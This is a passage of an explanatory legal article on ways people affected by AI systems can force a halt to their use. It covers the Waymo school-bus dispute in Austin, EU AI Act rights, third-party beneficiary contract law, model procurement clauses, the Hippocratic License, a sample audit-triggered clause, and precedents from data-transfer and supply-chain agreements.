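# Legal powers for people affected by an AI system to stop its use

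## Who is affected by an AI system without being party to its contract, and what can they do now?

Organisations routinely use AI systems on people who had no say in the decision. A landlord buys software that scores rental applicants, or a police force buys a system that matches faces in a crowd. The applicants and passers-by have no contract with the company that made the software. They can complain, and sometimes sue for money, but they can rarely stop its use. Several legal devices could provide a way to stop it: contract clauses that outsiders can enforce, rights to take over a failing service, rules that require an operator to pause after certain events, stop powers for workers' representatives, and court orders. Most of these are older than AI and come from fields such as housing, public procurement, labour and environmental law.

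The vendor is the organisation that supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, often as the vendor's customer. An affected non-party is a person whom the system affects but who has signed no contract for its supply or use. Under the rule of privity, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If a vendor guarantees to a deployer that its software will make few errors and it makes many, the deployer may sue, renegotiate, or do nothing because the errors do it little harm. The person who suffers the errors cannot sue on the guarantee unless the law treats her as a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties meant to benefit.

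### The Austin school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, operates in Austin, Texas. It writes the driving software and owns the fleet, so it is both vendor and deployer. Neither the children on the city's school buses nor the Austin Independent School District, which runs the buses, has a contract with Waymo.

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a car that had stopped for a bus could then drive on while the red lights were still flashing, because the software treated the car as holding up the bus. By October a Texas school district's bus cameras had recorded 12 such passes. The district's lawyers wrote to Waymo on 29 October asking for $2,100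 in unpaid fines and an immediate fix, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo began installing new software on 5 November and assured the district the same day that the update would resolve the problem.

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote again, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They had counted 19 passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

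Waymo declined. The district's police chief told WSMV that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who heads the defects office of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped as requested or planned to, but she did not order it to stop (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In early December, Carrier Management (2025) reported that, according to the district, Waymo was still refusing and another of its cars had passed a loading bus on 1 December. Waymo did not answer when reporters asked why it had refused.

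On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. In American law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal commitment to fix a safety defect. This one took no cars off the road because Waymo had finished installing the fix on 17 November. The company reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

A Waymo car passed a school bus on 12 January 2026, after the remedy. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past. Later that month, with 23 incidents on record, the district repeated its request. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had asked for the same thing. A district police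 official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that by March the district had issued 25 tickets and Waymo had paid all of them on time.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, this time covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations it had identified came after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's response that its cars have improved and have drawn no citations since March.

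The regulator's count supports the district's doubts about the November software, but it is less clear whether a pause would have made the children safer. No Waymo car hit a child at an Austin school bus, and human drivers pass buses too. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. The pause would also have idled the fleet for more than eight hours of every school day. But the district had no way to bring that question to anyone who could order a pause. The city could not help either, because a 2017 state law, quoted in the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*, bars local governments from regulating driverless cars.

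### Complaint, compensation and halt

The district complained to the company and to federal officials. A power to complain puts a grievance before somebody who may or may not act on it. A power to be compensated brings money after harm, and it did not apply in Austin because no collision had occurred. The tickets were fines, which punish a breach without repairing anyone's loss. Bot Mutiny gives the fine as $300 per ticket, so 25 of them come to $7,500, which is very little for a company of Alphabet's size. The district lacked a halting power, meaning a legal right to have the system, or one function of it, switched off whether or not the vendor and deployer agree.

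Waymo's case is unusual because one company fills both roles. In a more typical, hypothetical case, a city buys a system from a vendor to find fraud among welfare claimants. Each month the system flags 200 claimants, and each flag freezes that person's payments for six weeks. The vendor has promised the city that at most 10% of flags will be wrong, but claimants suspect the true figure is 30%.

The system freezes the payments of 200 people a month. If the promise holds, 20 of those freezes are wrong, and if the claimants are right, 60 are. Because each freeze lasts six weeks, about 275 people are without payments at any one time, and on the claimants' figure more than 80 of them have done nothing wrong. A claimant who appeals may get her money back, with arrears, but winning her appeal does not protect the 200 people whose payments are frozen the next month.

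The dispute over the error rate would be easy to settle by checking 50 flags at random. About five should be wrong if the vendor is right, and about 15 if the claimants are. But only the city and the vendor hold the records, and the contract doesn't require either to show them to the claimants.

### What the AI rules now provide

The European Union's AI Act gives people outside the contract two rights of their own. One is the right to complain under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures. The Article sets no deadline for an answer, and the complainant cannot require the authority to stop anything.

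Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person may ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The deployer must have based the decision on the system's output, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her. She must also consider its effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights adverse. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, except those in critical infrastructure.

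A claimant in the invented city could therefore learn what part the system had played in freezing her own payments, but not how often it was wrong about other people. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, is more sceptical about the right's practical effect, partly because EU data-protection law already contains a similar right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

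The timetable further weakens both rights. Articles 85 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties that follow, apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Those rules were also originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national enforcement bodies.

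On the most natural reading, nobody can use Article 86 against a benefits-scoring system before December 2027, although a claimant's lawyer might argue that the Annex III list already exists and that this is enough. Article 85 is similarly limited, because a complaint needs an infringement and most of the duties that such a system could breach are not yet in force. Systems that public authorities already use when the duties begin have until August 2030 to comply.

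Enforcement is also weak. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching provisions listed in the Act, but Article 86 is not on the list, so any penalty for refusing an explanation depends on what each member state enacts. Each member state also decides whether and how far its public authorities can be fined, which matters when the deployer is a city. The Act requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system in some circumstances, but the deployer is the first to judge whether those circumstances have arisen.

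In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued memo M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. For "high-impact" systems it required testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people harmed by a decision to appeal. An agency had to discontinue a system that fell short, unless its own chief AI officer waived the requirement, so the decision to stop a system stayed with the agency. American courts do not ordinarily let private people sue to enforce instructions like this one, which are internal to the executive branch, and the memo does not bind cities.

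### Property rules and liability rules

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a 1972 article by the American lawyers Guido Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed, introduced legal theory's standard terms for the difference between paying for harm and needing permission to cause it. Under a property rule, nobody may proceed without the right holder's consent. If a factory's smoke drifts over the house of a neighbour who holds a right to clean air, the factory must buy her consent at a price she accepts, or stop. Under a liability rule, the factory may go ahead but must pay a price set by a court or some other public body. Calabresi and Melamed also described a rule under which the neighbour may shut the factory down but must pay for the owner's loss.

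A power to stop an AI system's use is close to a property rule. Waymo's position in Austin was closer to a liability rule with a low price, since it could keep driving as long as it paid the tickets.

EU law now has one AI rule built largely around consent. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people, unless the depicted person has explicitly agreed to the images. The ban resembles a property rule because her consent decides what is lawful, but under the Act itself she enforces it through the ordinary power to complain to an authority. Other national remedies remain open to her.

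Calabresi and Melamed's main argument for liability rules is that bargaining breaks down when many people must agree, because each can hold out for more. This is a serious objection to giving people a veto over AI systems that process them in bulk. If every flagged claimant could veto the city's system, the city would soon have to stop using it. Even by the claimants' own figure, 140 of the system's 200 monthly flags are correct, and the people correctly flagged have the strongest reason to veto it.

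A liability rule also has a weakness, because somebody must set the price high enough. Six weeks without income may lead to a missed rent payment and then an eviction. Few people in that position sue, so the city would seldom pay close to the full cost of its errors and would have little reason to switch the system off. A halting power can avoid the veto problem if one person's refusal is not enough to trigger it.

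### The five parts of a halting power

Any power to stop an AI system needs a holder who may invoke it, a trigger (the event or finding that allows its use), a decision-maker who rules on whether the trigger has occurred, an order that fixes what must stop and for how long, and a sanction for ignoring the order. The Austin request had a holder, a trigger and a precisely drafted order, but it lacked an adequate decision-maker and sanction.

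Texas has since created a procedure with all five. Companies have needed a state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially since 28 May 2026, and the public can now submit safety complaints, according to the motor vehicles department's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists the steps. The department notifies the company and gives it time to correct the problem. If the company does not certify a correction, the department issues a decision, which the company can have reviewed and then take to an administrative hearing. The hearing must take place within 60 days of the department's request for one, or the company gets its authorisation back at once.

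| Part | The Austin district's request (2025) | The Texas procedure (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The district, by letter | The state department; the public may only complain to it |
| Trigger | Further passes after Waymo's assurance | Operation that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury |
| Decision-maker | Waymo | The department, then a hearings office |
| Order | No driverless operation at school-bus hours | Suspension, restriction or revocation of the authorisation |
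| Sanction | None, apart from a ticket for each pass | Further commercial operation becomes unlawful |

This procedure gives a school district no advantage over any other complainant. The district would also have to persuade the department that serious injury was likely, which is a high threshold in a case like Austin's, where the cars repeatedly broke the law but hurt nobody.

In the benefits-scoring example, each part is a separate choice. The holder could be a single claimant, though a claimants' association or an ombudsman would be less exposed to the objection about vetoes. The trigger could be an error rate above the promised 10% in a random sample, but this works only if the holder can obtain the sample. An independent auditor or a court could decide. The order could end only the automatic freezes and leave the flags as leads for human investigators, so that the city keeps looking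 for fraud while innocent claimants keep being paid. The sanction could be a penalty payment, fixed in advance, for each day the city disobeys.

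## Can a contract clause give outsiders the right to stop an AI system?

Suppose a welfare claimant in the invented city wants to enforce the vendor's 10% guarantee herself. To overcome privity as a third-party beneficiary, she must show that the city and the vendor meant to give her a right, not just that she would have been better off if the vendor had met the guarantee.

Even if she succeeds, she gets only what the contract promises. The vendor promised accuracy but did not promise to switch off an inaccurate system. A court might make the vendor pay for the errors or reduce them, but it would have to read the contract very loosely to order a shutdown. For outsiders to have a contractual power to stop a system, the contract therefore needs both a promise to stop it and a right for outsiders to enforce that promise.

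### The American rules

In the United States, whether outsiders can enforce a contract clause is mostly a matter of state law. State courts rely heavily on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement binds a court only where the court adopts it.

The doctrine grew out of an 1859 New York case about a gambling debt. Hawley owed Lawrence $300. He lent that amount to Fox, who promised in return to pay Lawrence but didn't. The court let Lawrence sue Fox, although the two had no contract. *Third-Party Beneficiaries of Government Contracts*, a 2022 note in the Michigan Law Review, stresses that Lawrence could not have sued Hawley, because New York courts did not enforce gambling debts. Lawrence's only legal claim came from the contract between Hawley and Fox.

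Under Section 302 of the Restatement, intended beneficiaries may sue, but incidental ones may not. An outsider is an intended beneficiary if her right to enforce the promise is appropriate for carrying out the parties' intention and either the promise settles a money debt that the promisee (the party who obtained the promise) owes her, as in Lawrence's case, or the circumstances indicate that the promisee meant to give her the benefit of the promise.

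The welfare claimant would struggle to meet that further condition, because the city had its own reason to want an accuracy guarantee: false flags waste its investigators' time. If the contract contains nothing more, her position resembles that of a café owner who loses lunch sales because a builder finishes the office block next door late.

Specific performance, a court order to carry out a promise instead of paying for its breach, is the remedy that matters most for stopping an AI system. Under Section 307, either the promisee or the beneficiary may ask for it where it is otherwise appropriate.

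Section 311 covers what happens if the parties change their minds. The Illinois Supreme Court adopted it in *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997), a case that arose from the sale of a John Deere dealership. One of the buyers still owed the sellers money, and a man who later bought half of his shares promised to take over half of the debt. The newcomer then settled with the buyer's bank instead, for $83,385, and the sellers sued him. Under an Illinois rule from 1884, the two men could not have changed the sellers' right without the sellers' consent once they had signed their agreement. The court replaced that rule with section 311, which most states already followed.

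Under section 311, the parties may change or cancel the outsider's right until she changes her position in justified reliance on the promise, sues on it, or agrees to it at the request of one of the parties. They may not do so if the contract makes her right irrevocable.

Many American contracts also contain a standard clause saying that only the parties may enforce them. Courts usually respect such clauses but sometimes disagree about what they cover. The Michigan note cites two federal rulings from 2010 on the same agreement between mortgage companies and Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage buyer. A court in California found a clear intent to benefit eligible borrowers, while a court in Massachusetts held that the agreement's plain language ruled out their claims.

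### England and Germany

English law kept the privity rule until the UK Parliament's *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*. Under section 1, an outsider may enforce a term if the contract expressly says she may. She may also enforce a term that purports to confer a benefit on her, unless the contract, properly read, shows that the parties did not intend her to enforce it. Either way, the contract must identify her by name, as a member of a class or by description. She need not exist when the parties sign, so a term for "anyone who claims welfare payments from the city" would cover people who first claim years later. The bare 10% guarantee does not identify anyone, so the claimant would lose on that ground alone.

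An outsider who qualifies can get any remedy that a party could have had, including an injunction. Under section 2, the parties need her consent to alter or cancel her right once she has told the promisor (the party who made the promise) that she accepts the term. They also need it once she has relied on the term, if the promisor knows this or could reasonably have foreseen it. An English claimant can therefore secure her right by sending a letter of acceptance, which takes effect when the promisor receives it. Under the American section 311, an unsolicited letter would not secure her right.

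The parties can avoid all this by adding a sentence to the contract. Section 2 lets them reserve the power to change the term without her consent, and section 1 lets them make clear that no outsider may enforce it. According to *The Contracts Rights of Third Parties Act 1999*, an article by the law firm CMS, the construction industry lobbied to keep building contracts out of the Act. The Lord Chancellor refused, but the drafters of several standard building contracts then excluded the Act themselves. A software vendor can also exclude it in its standard terms.

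Germany never had the English difficulty, because section 328 of its Civil Code, as translated in LawEuro's *Promise of performance to a third party*, allows a contract to give an outsider the right to demand performance directly. If the contract is silent, a court infers from the circumstances, especially the contract's purpose, whether she has this right and whether the parties may still withdraw it. A German claimant could therefore argue from the purpose of the 10% guarantee even though it does not mention her, but the city's interest in saving its investigators' time would count against her in Germany too. Most of continental Europe accepted similar rules during the twentieth century, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Contract in Favour of a Third Party*.

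### Why public contracts are the hardest case

In a loose sense every sensible city contract is for the benefit of the public, and American judges have long worried about where a contractor's liability would end. In 1928 New York's highest court rejected a claim by the owner of a burnt warehouse against a water company that had promised the city a certain pressure in the fire hydrants. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that a city contract could give residents a right to sue, but only if it showed an intention that the company should answer to them individually as well as to the city. He reasoned that without that limit the company would carry an overwhelming risk for a modest fee.

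Section 313 of the Restatement reflects the same worry. A company that contracts with a government to serve the public does not owe members of the public consequential damages (compensation for further losses, such as the warehouse) unless the contract provides for that liability or, in a narrow exception, the government would itself be liable to them. Read literally, this limit does not apply to somebody who only wants a court to order the company to perform. The Michigan note criticizes courts for often applying the strict standard to such claims anyway. A Wisconsin court did observe the difference in 1999. It agreed that a sewer contractor's promise to keep the road open was meant to help the businesses along it, but rejected one firm's claim because the firm wanted lost profits, not an injunction.

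The U.S. Supreme Court's *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011) added another obstacle. Federal law caps the prices that drug companies may charge certain hospitals and clinics, most of which serve poor patients. Each company joins the programme by signing a standard agreement with the federal health department, promising to respect the cap. Santa Clara County in California, which ran several of these facilities, sued nine companies for overcharging. It admitted that the statute gave it no right to sue and relied instead on the agreements, which specifically named such facilities as the recipients of the discount.

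All eight justices who took part ruled against the county. The agreements had no negotiable terms and only repeated the statute, so a suit to enforce an agreement was in effect a suit to enforce the statute. Congress had put the health department in charge of the programme, and potentially thousands of separate lawsuits would have taken that control away. The department's inspector general had reported that official enforcement was weak and estimated that facilities overpaid by $3.9 million in June 2005 alone. The justices answered that Congress had responded by strengthening the department's powers, not by inviting the facilities to sue.

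One of the justices' arguments could also be used against people affected by an AI system. Congress had barred the health department from revealing individual companies' drug prices. The justices inferred that Congress could not have meant for the hospitals to sue, since the hospitals couldn't get the information they would need. Welfare claimants cannot see the vendor's error records either. That secrecy is a good reason to want outside enforcement, but under the justices' reasoning it can also be evidence that nobody intended to allow it. The comparison is imperfect, because a statute kept the drug prices secret, while only the city's and vendor's own choices keep the error records from claimants.

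*Astra* matters for AI because public buyers often copy legal duties into their contracts. If the city's contract requires the vendor to obey an anti-discrimination law that gives claimants no right to sue the vendor, an American court may decide that repeating the law in the contract does not give them that right.

In *Astra*, the county had accused the companies only of breaking the statutory price cap, so outsiders have a stronger case for enforcing a promise that goes beyond any statute, such as a maximum error rate. The justices also left open whether a government agency may expressly authorise outsiders to sue. *Astra* concerned federal contracts, whereas state law would govern a city's, but this difference helps outsiders only a little. In *Cooper v. Charter Communications* (2014), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited *Astra* as further support when it applied Massachusetts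 law to town cable licences.

### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) provides ready-made terms for European public bodies buying AI. The clauses are optional. They are a working document and do not represent the Commission's official position. A city would attach them as a schedule to its main agreement with the vendor.

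The clauses would give the invented city a good deal of control. Under article 7, the vendor must design the system so that its human overseers can bring it to a safe halt through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The city would write the 10% limit into the annex on accuracy. Under article 13, a vendor that has reason to think the system breaches the clauses must correct it immediately and inform the city, even if the city has not complained.

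Article 20 allows the city to commission an audit once a calendar year and after any substantial modification. The city pays the auditor, and it also pays the vendor a reasonable fee for its work on the audit unless the audit reveals a breach. If the auditor found that 30% of flags were wrong, the city could publish that conclusion and set the vendor a deadline. A vendor that missed the deadline would be in default, and the city could then seek the remedies in the main agreement and national law.

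The city could also do nothing, because no clause obliges it to commission the audit or press the button. The vendor owes all of these duties to the city. A claimant who learned that the system was wrong three times in ten could ask the city to use its rights.

Article 14, which is optional, deals most directly with people affected by the system. The vendor must help the city explain individual decisions, if necessary by handing over source code and details of the data sets. The city may pass this on so that the people concerned can verify how the system reached its output. That is potentially far more than the explanation a claimant could demand under the AI Act. But the vendor has to help only if the city asks, and the claimant cannot make that request on the city's behalf.

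The clauses neither give outsiders a right to enforce them nor exclude one. Under a rule like Germany's, a claimant could argue that the provisions on risk and oversight are meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and that she should be able to rely on them. This argument would be weak because the clauses consistently name the public body as the party that may make demands. The city and the vendor could easily add a right for claimants to their main agreement.

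### A licence that lets outsiders sue

Some software authors have tried to write such a right into the licence, the copyright owner's permission to use the code. Ordinary open-source licences allow the code to be used for any purpose. The developer Coraline Ada Ehmke released the first Hippocratic License to forbid harmful uses. Its third version, Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021), permits use only if the user meets standards drawn mostly from human-rights treaties, including bans on discrimination and on arbitrary interference with privacy. Software authors can add optional modules, such as one against organisations that take part in mass surveillance.

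Suppose the city's vendor had built the fraud system on code under this licence. Everyone who uses the code is a licensee, so the city would be one too. A claimant who believed the system discriminated would proceed as follows.

1. She notifies the city of the violation, and under section 7.1 the city has 30 days to remedy it.
2. If the city does not, it loses its rights in the software as against the copyright owner.
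3. Under section 4.2, she may sue the city herself under negligence law for the harm done to her.
4. Under section 8.2, she may ask for an injunction or for an order to perform the licence's terms.

If a court finds a violation, section 7.3 ends the city's rights immediately. To discourage challenges to the standards, section 8.4 also ends the software rights of any licensee that persuades a court to strike one down.

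A welfare claimant may not meet the licence's definition of who can sue. The licence reserves these rights for a "Supply Chain Impacted Party", a person directly affected by the production or distribution of what the licensee offers. This plainly covers a worker in a supplier's factory, but a welfare claimant would have to argue that fraud checks are part of distributing the city's service. She could point to section 4.1, which also mentions people affected by violations of the standards, though the city's lawyer could dispute this in many ways.

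Her position is also weaker than the copyright owner's. Once the 30 days have run out, the claim for copyright infringement belongs to the owner, who may not want to bring it. The owner could also sell the city an ordinary licence for the same code. Section 8.8 lets the licensor and licensee amend the licence in writing and doesn't mention anyone else's consent.

Bruce Perens, the best-known critic of the Hippocratic License, argued against it in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*. Perens, who wrote the rules that became the Open Source Definition, was responding to the licence's first version, a single sentence against knowingly harming "underprivileged individuals or groups". He thought a court would find it unclear, since competing businesses harm one another economically, wars against tyrants harm the losers, and enforcing the licence would itself harm somebody.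 He added that many of the worst offenders are governments that copyright law may not reach, that users have not sufficiently consented to such terms, and that better legislation would protect vulnerable people more effectively.

The University of California once licensed a circuit simulator called SPICE on terms that barred the South African police from using it. The ban was still there when Perens came across the licence, long after apartheid had ended. Partly for this reason, he wrote rules that forbid open-source licences to discriminate against any group or field of activity.

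Corporate Accountability Lab's *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL 3.0)*, the drafters' account of the new version, answers some of these objections. The standards now rest on international human-rights norms, which are far more precise than the original sentence and resolve much of the complaint about vagueness. The account also explains the right to sue, noting that other ethical licences let the author withdraw permission but seldom offer anything to the people harmed. The new version is a real improvement on the first, but it does not help against a government that is immune from suit. It also still conflicts with the Open Source Definition, so developers who accept only open-source code will avoid software under this licence, and the licence protects people only where that software is used.

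The account calls the licence the most enforceable of its kind to date, but it bases this on the licence's wording and describes no lawsuit in which a harmed outsider has used it.

### A clause for the benefits-scoring example

A clause for the invented city can avoid some of these difficulties by using a number as its trigger. The version below assumes the city has a Claimants' Association, which the contract names.

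> 1. Every three months an independent auditor shall check 50 randomly chosen flags and send the results to the City, the Vendor and the Claimants' Association.
> 2. If ten or more of the 50 flags are wrong, the Vendor shall switch off the automatic freezing of payments within five working days, and the City shall not freeze payments because of a flag alone. Both duties last until an audit finds fewer than ten wrong flags.
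> 3. This clause is for the benefit of everyone who claims welfare payments from the City. The Association may enforce it in court against the City and the Vendor, in its own name and without waiting for either of them to act. It may seek an order to perform but not damages. No other term of this agreement limits this right.
> 4. The City and the Vendor may not change or remove this clause without the Association's written consent.
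> 5. If the Association wins, the losing party shall pay the Association's reasonable legal costs. If the Association loses, it owes costs only if its claim was abusive.

The threshold is ten wrong flags out of 50, or 20%, even though the vendor promised 10%, because small samples vary. If exactly 10% of all flags are wrong, a sample of 50 will still contain six or more wrong ones about 38% of the time, so a threshold of six would often stop a system that met the vendor's promise. A threshold of ten would do so in about 2.5% of audits, or roughly one year in ten. If the claimants are right that 30% of flags are wrong, the audit will reach the threshold about 96% of the time.

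Only the Association can invoke the clause, so no single claimant who was correctly flagged can stop the system. The clause's express wording satisfies section 1 of the English Act and would be strong evidence of intention under sections 302 and 313 of the Restatement. The 10% limit is also a promise that no statute contains, which helps distinguish the clause from the agreements in *Astra*.

The words "without waiting for either of them to act" are there because of *Cooper*. Massachusetts cable customers had lost service in a snowstorm, and the town's licence required the company to credit such customers directly. The First Circuit agreed that this term seemed meant for them but still rejected their contract claim. Under the licence, the town could enforce the term by notifying the company, giving it 30 days to respond and holding a public hearing, and the judges would not let customers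 bypass that procedure.

A claimant who is in dispute with the Association has no remedy under the clause, and the Association might run out of money or come to depend on city grants. A more cautious draft would name an ombudsman as a substitute for the Association.

The draft also leaves the vendor free to use against an outsider the defences it has against the city. English and American law both normally allow this, so the vendor might refuse to act because the city had not paid its bills. The English Act lets the parties expressly exclude such defences, and the clause should do so.

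**Can the city and the vendor delete the clause?** Paragraph 4 prevents them from revoking the right without the Association's consent, a restriction that section 311 and the English section 2 both allow. Without that paragraph, they could cancel the clause the week before a bad audit, provided that the Association had not yet relied on it, sued or, in England, sent its letter.

Whether a city should bind itself this way is open to dispute. The Michigan note argues that governments are unusually unreliable at enforcing their own contracts, because they may secure a promise for a weak group and later give way to a stronger one. But voters elect new councils partly to change what the old ones did, and a clause that only the Association can release would hold a new council to its predecessor's bargain for the length of the contract.

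Paragraph 4 does not stop the contract from ending. When the contract expires, the city can buy another system on terms that leave the Association out.

American courts normally make each side pay its own legal costs unless a statute or the contract provides otherwise. In England the loser usually pays both sides' costs, which could ruin a small association. Paragraph 5 deals with both rules, although an English judge makes the final decision on costs. The Association still has to find a lawyer willing to take the case. Many American lawyers represent poor clients in return for a share of the damages, but paragraph 3 rules out damages, so the prospect of recovering fees from the city or the vendor would have to be enough to attract one.

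A court could order the audit if the city or the vendor had skipped it. After a bad audit, it could order the vendor to switch off the freeze and the city to stop acting on flags alone. It could not use this clause to ban the software or compensate anyone for a missed rent payment, and investigators would still use the flags as leads.

Giving up damages addresses Cardozo's fear of unlimited liability and makes the clause easier for the vendor to accept. But courts have discretion over whether to grant specific performance or an injunction, so even a clear breach does not guarantee either.

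The hardest step is getting the city and the vendor to agree to the clause. The claimants take no part in the negotiations, the vendor would rather not have the clause, and the city may not want to limit its options. A city council could solve this by requiring the clause in every contract for automated benefit decisions. The requirement would also apply to the next vendor, unless a later council repealed it.

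## What happened when outsiders tried to enforce such clauses in other fields?

A city council that required a claimants' clause in every contract would be copying a method from EU data-protection law. Companies need safeguards to send personal data to a country whose laws the European Commission has not approved. One accepted safeguard is a standard contract, written by the Commission and signed by the sender and recipient, that gives rights to people who don't sign it. Factory workers, farmworkers and neighbourhood groups have also relied on agreements with or between companies, with very different results.

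### The EU's data-transfer contract

The current standard clauses are an annex to the European Commission's *Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914*. Under Clause 3, the people the data describes may enforce most of the contract against both the sender and the recipient. The companies cannot remove this right by agreement. Clause 2 forbids them to change the wording, Clause 5 gives the standard clauses priority over their other agreements, and the law they choose to govern the contract must recognise third-party rights.

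The contract also requires the sender to suspend transfers in some cases. Under Clause 16, it must do so if the recipient breaches the clauses or cannot comply with them. Under Clause 14, it must do so if local laws interfere with compliance, for example by letting a government demand the data, and either the sender considers that no safeguard would be enough or a regulator tells it to suspend transfers. Clause 3 lists the provisions that outsiders may not enforce, and neither duty is on the list. A person could therefore ask a court in the EU to order a suspension. A non-profit organisation may represent her, and she can claim compensation for any harm.

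Few people seem to have used this power. No well-known judgment has stopped a transfer based on Clause 3, although lower-court cases and private settlements may have gone unreported. One reason is that Clause 3 does not let outsiders enforce the audit provisions when the recipient works on the sender's instructions, as a cloud company does. A person can demand a free copy of the contract, but the copy won't show whether the recipient is breaking it. Her loss is also usually too small to justify a lawsuit, and she can complain to a regulator for free.

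In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, asked the Irish data-protection authority to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The dispute went twice to the EU's highest court. The second ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2020), upheld an earlier version of the standard clauses. But it also required regulators to suspend or ban transfers if the recipient cannot honour the clauses and the sender has not stopped the transfers itself.

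In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its data transfers to the United States by October. In July the Commission approved a new data arrangement with the United States, which gave Meta another legal basis for the transfers. Schrems had won in court twice in the ten years since his first complaint, but the transfers continued.

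Suppose the invented city is in the EU and its vendor analyses claims on servers outside the EU. A claimant who won under Clause 16 would stop only the flow of data to those servers. The vendor could move the work to servers inside the EU and keep flagging people at the same error rate.

One provision, Clause 10, does cover automated decisions. It forbids a recipient that uses the data for its own purposes to make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless she explicitly consents or the law of the recipient's country authorises such decisions with suitable safeguards. Outsiders may enforce this ban. It would not help the welfare claimant, because the city decides to freeze her payments and the vendor only works for the city.

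### Wal-Mart's code for its suppliers

In 1992 the American retailer Wal-Mart wrote a code of labour standards and put it into its contracts with foreign suppliers. A supplier that broke the code, or refused an inspection, could lose all its orders. Workers at suppliers in five countries, including China and Bangladesh, sued Wal-Mart in California in 2005. They alleged that only 8% of the audits in 2004 were unannounced, that inspectors were under pressure to write good reports, and that Wal-Mart's low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the code.

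The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the workers in 2009 in *Jane Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.*, even assuming that their factual allegations were true. The workers relied on the code's statement that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to monitor the standards. The judges noted that this statement appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and that the code set out consequences for suppliers but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. They concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without promising to use it, so the workers had no promise to enforce.

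The workers also argued that the suppliers had promised Wal-Mart decent working conditions for the workers' benefit. But an outsider can normally sue only the party that made the promise, which was not Wal-Mart. The court did not decide whether the workers could have sued their own employers under the code. Winning such a suit would not have obliged Wal-Mart to cancel any orders.

A welfare claimant would face the same problem under the Commission's model clauses for buying AI, which allow but do not require a city to audit its vendor. Companies also have a reason to keep their promises vague. After the trial court dismissed the Wal-Mart case, the law firm Proskauer's *Claims of Foreign Workers Get Mixed Reception in California Federal Courts* advised multinationals to consider adding legal disclaimers to their supplier codes and enforcing the codes aggressively.

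### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. The following month, clothing brands and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013). Because the unions were parties to the agreement, they did not need to show that anyone had meant to benefit them in order to enforce it.

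Each brand that signed the Accord promised to make its suppliers accept inspections and repairs, so the Accord affected the factories even though they had not signed it.

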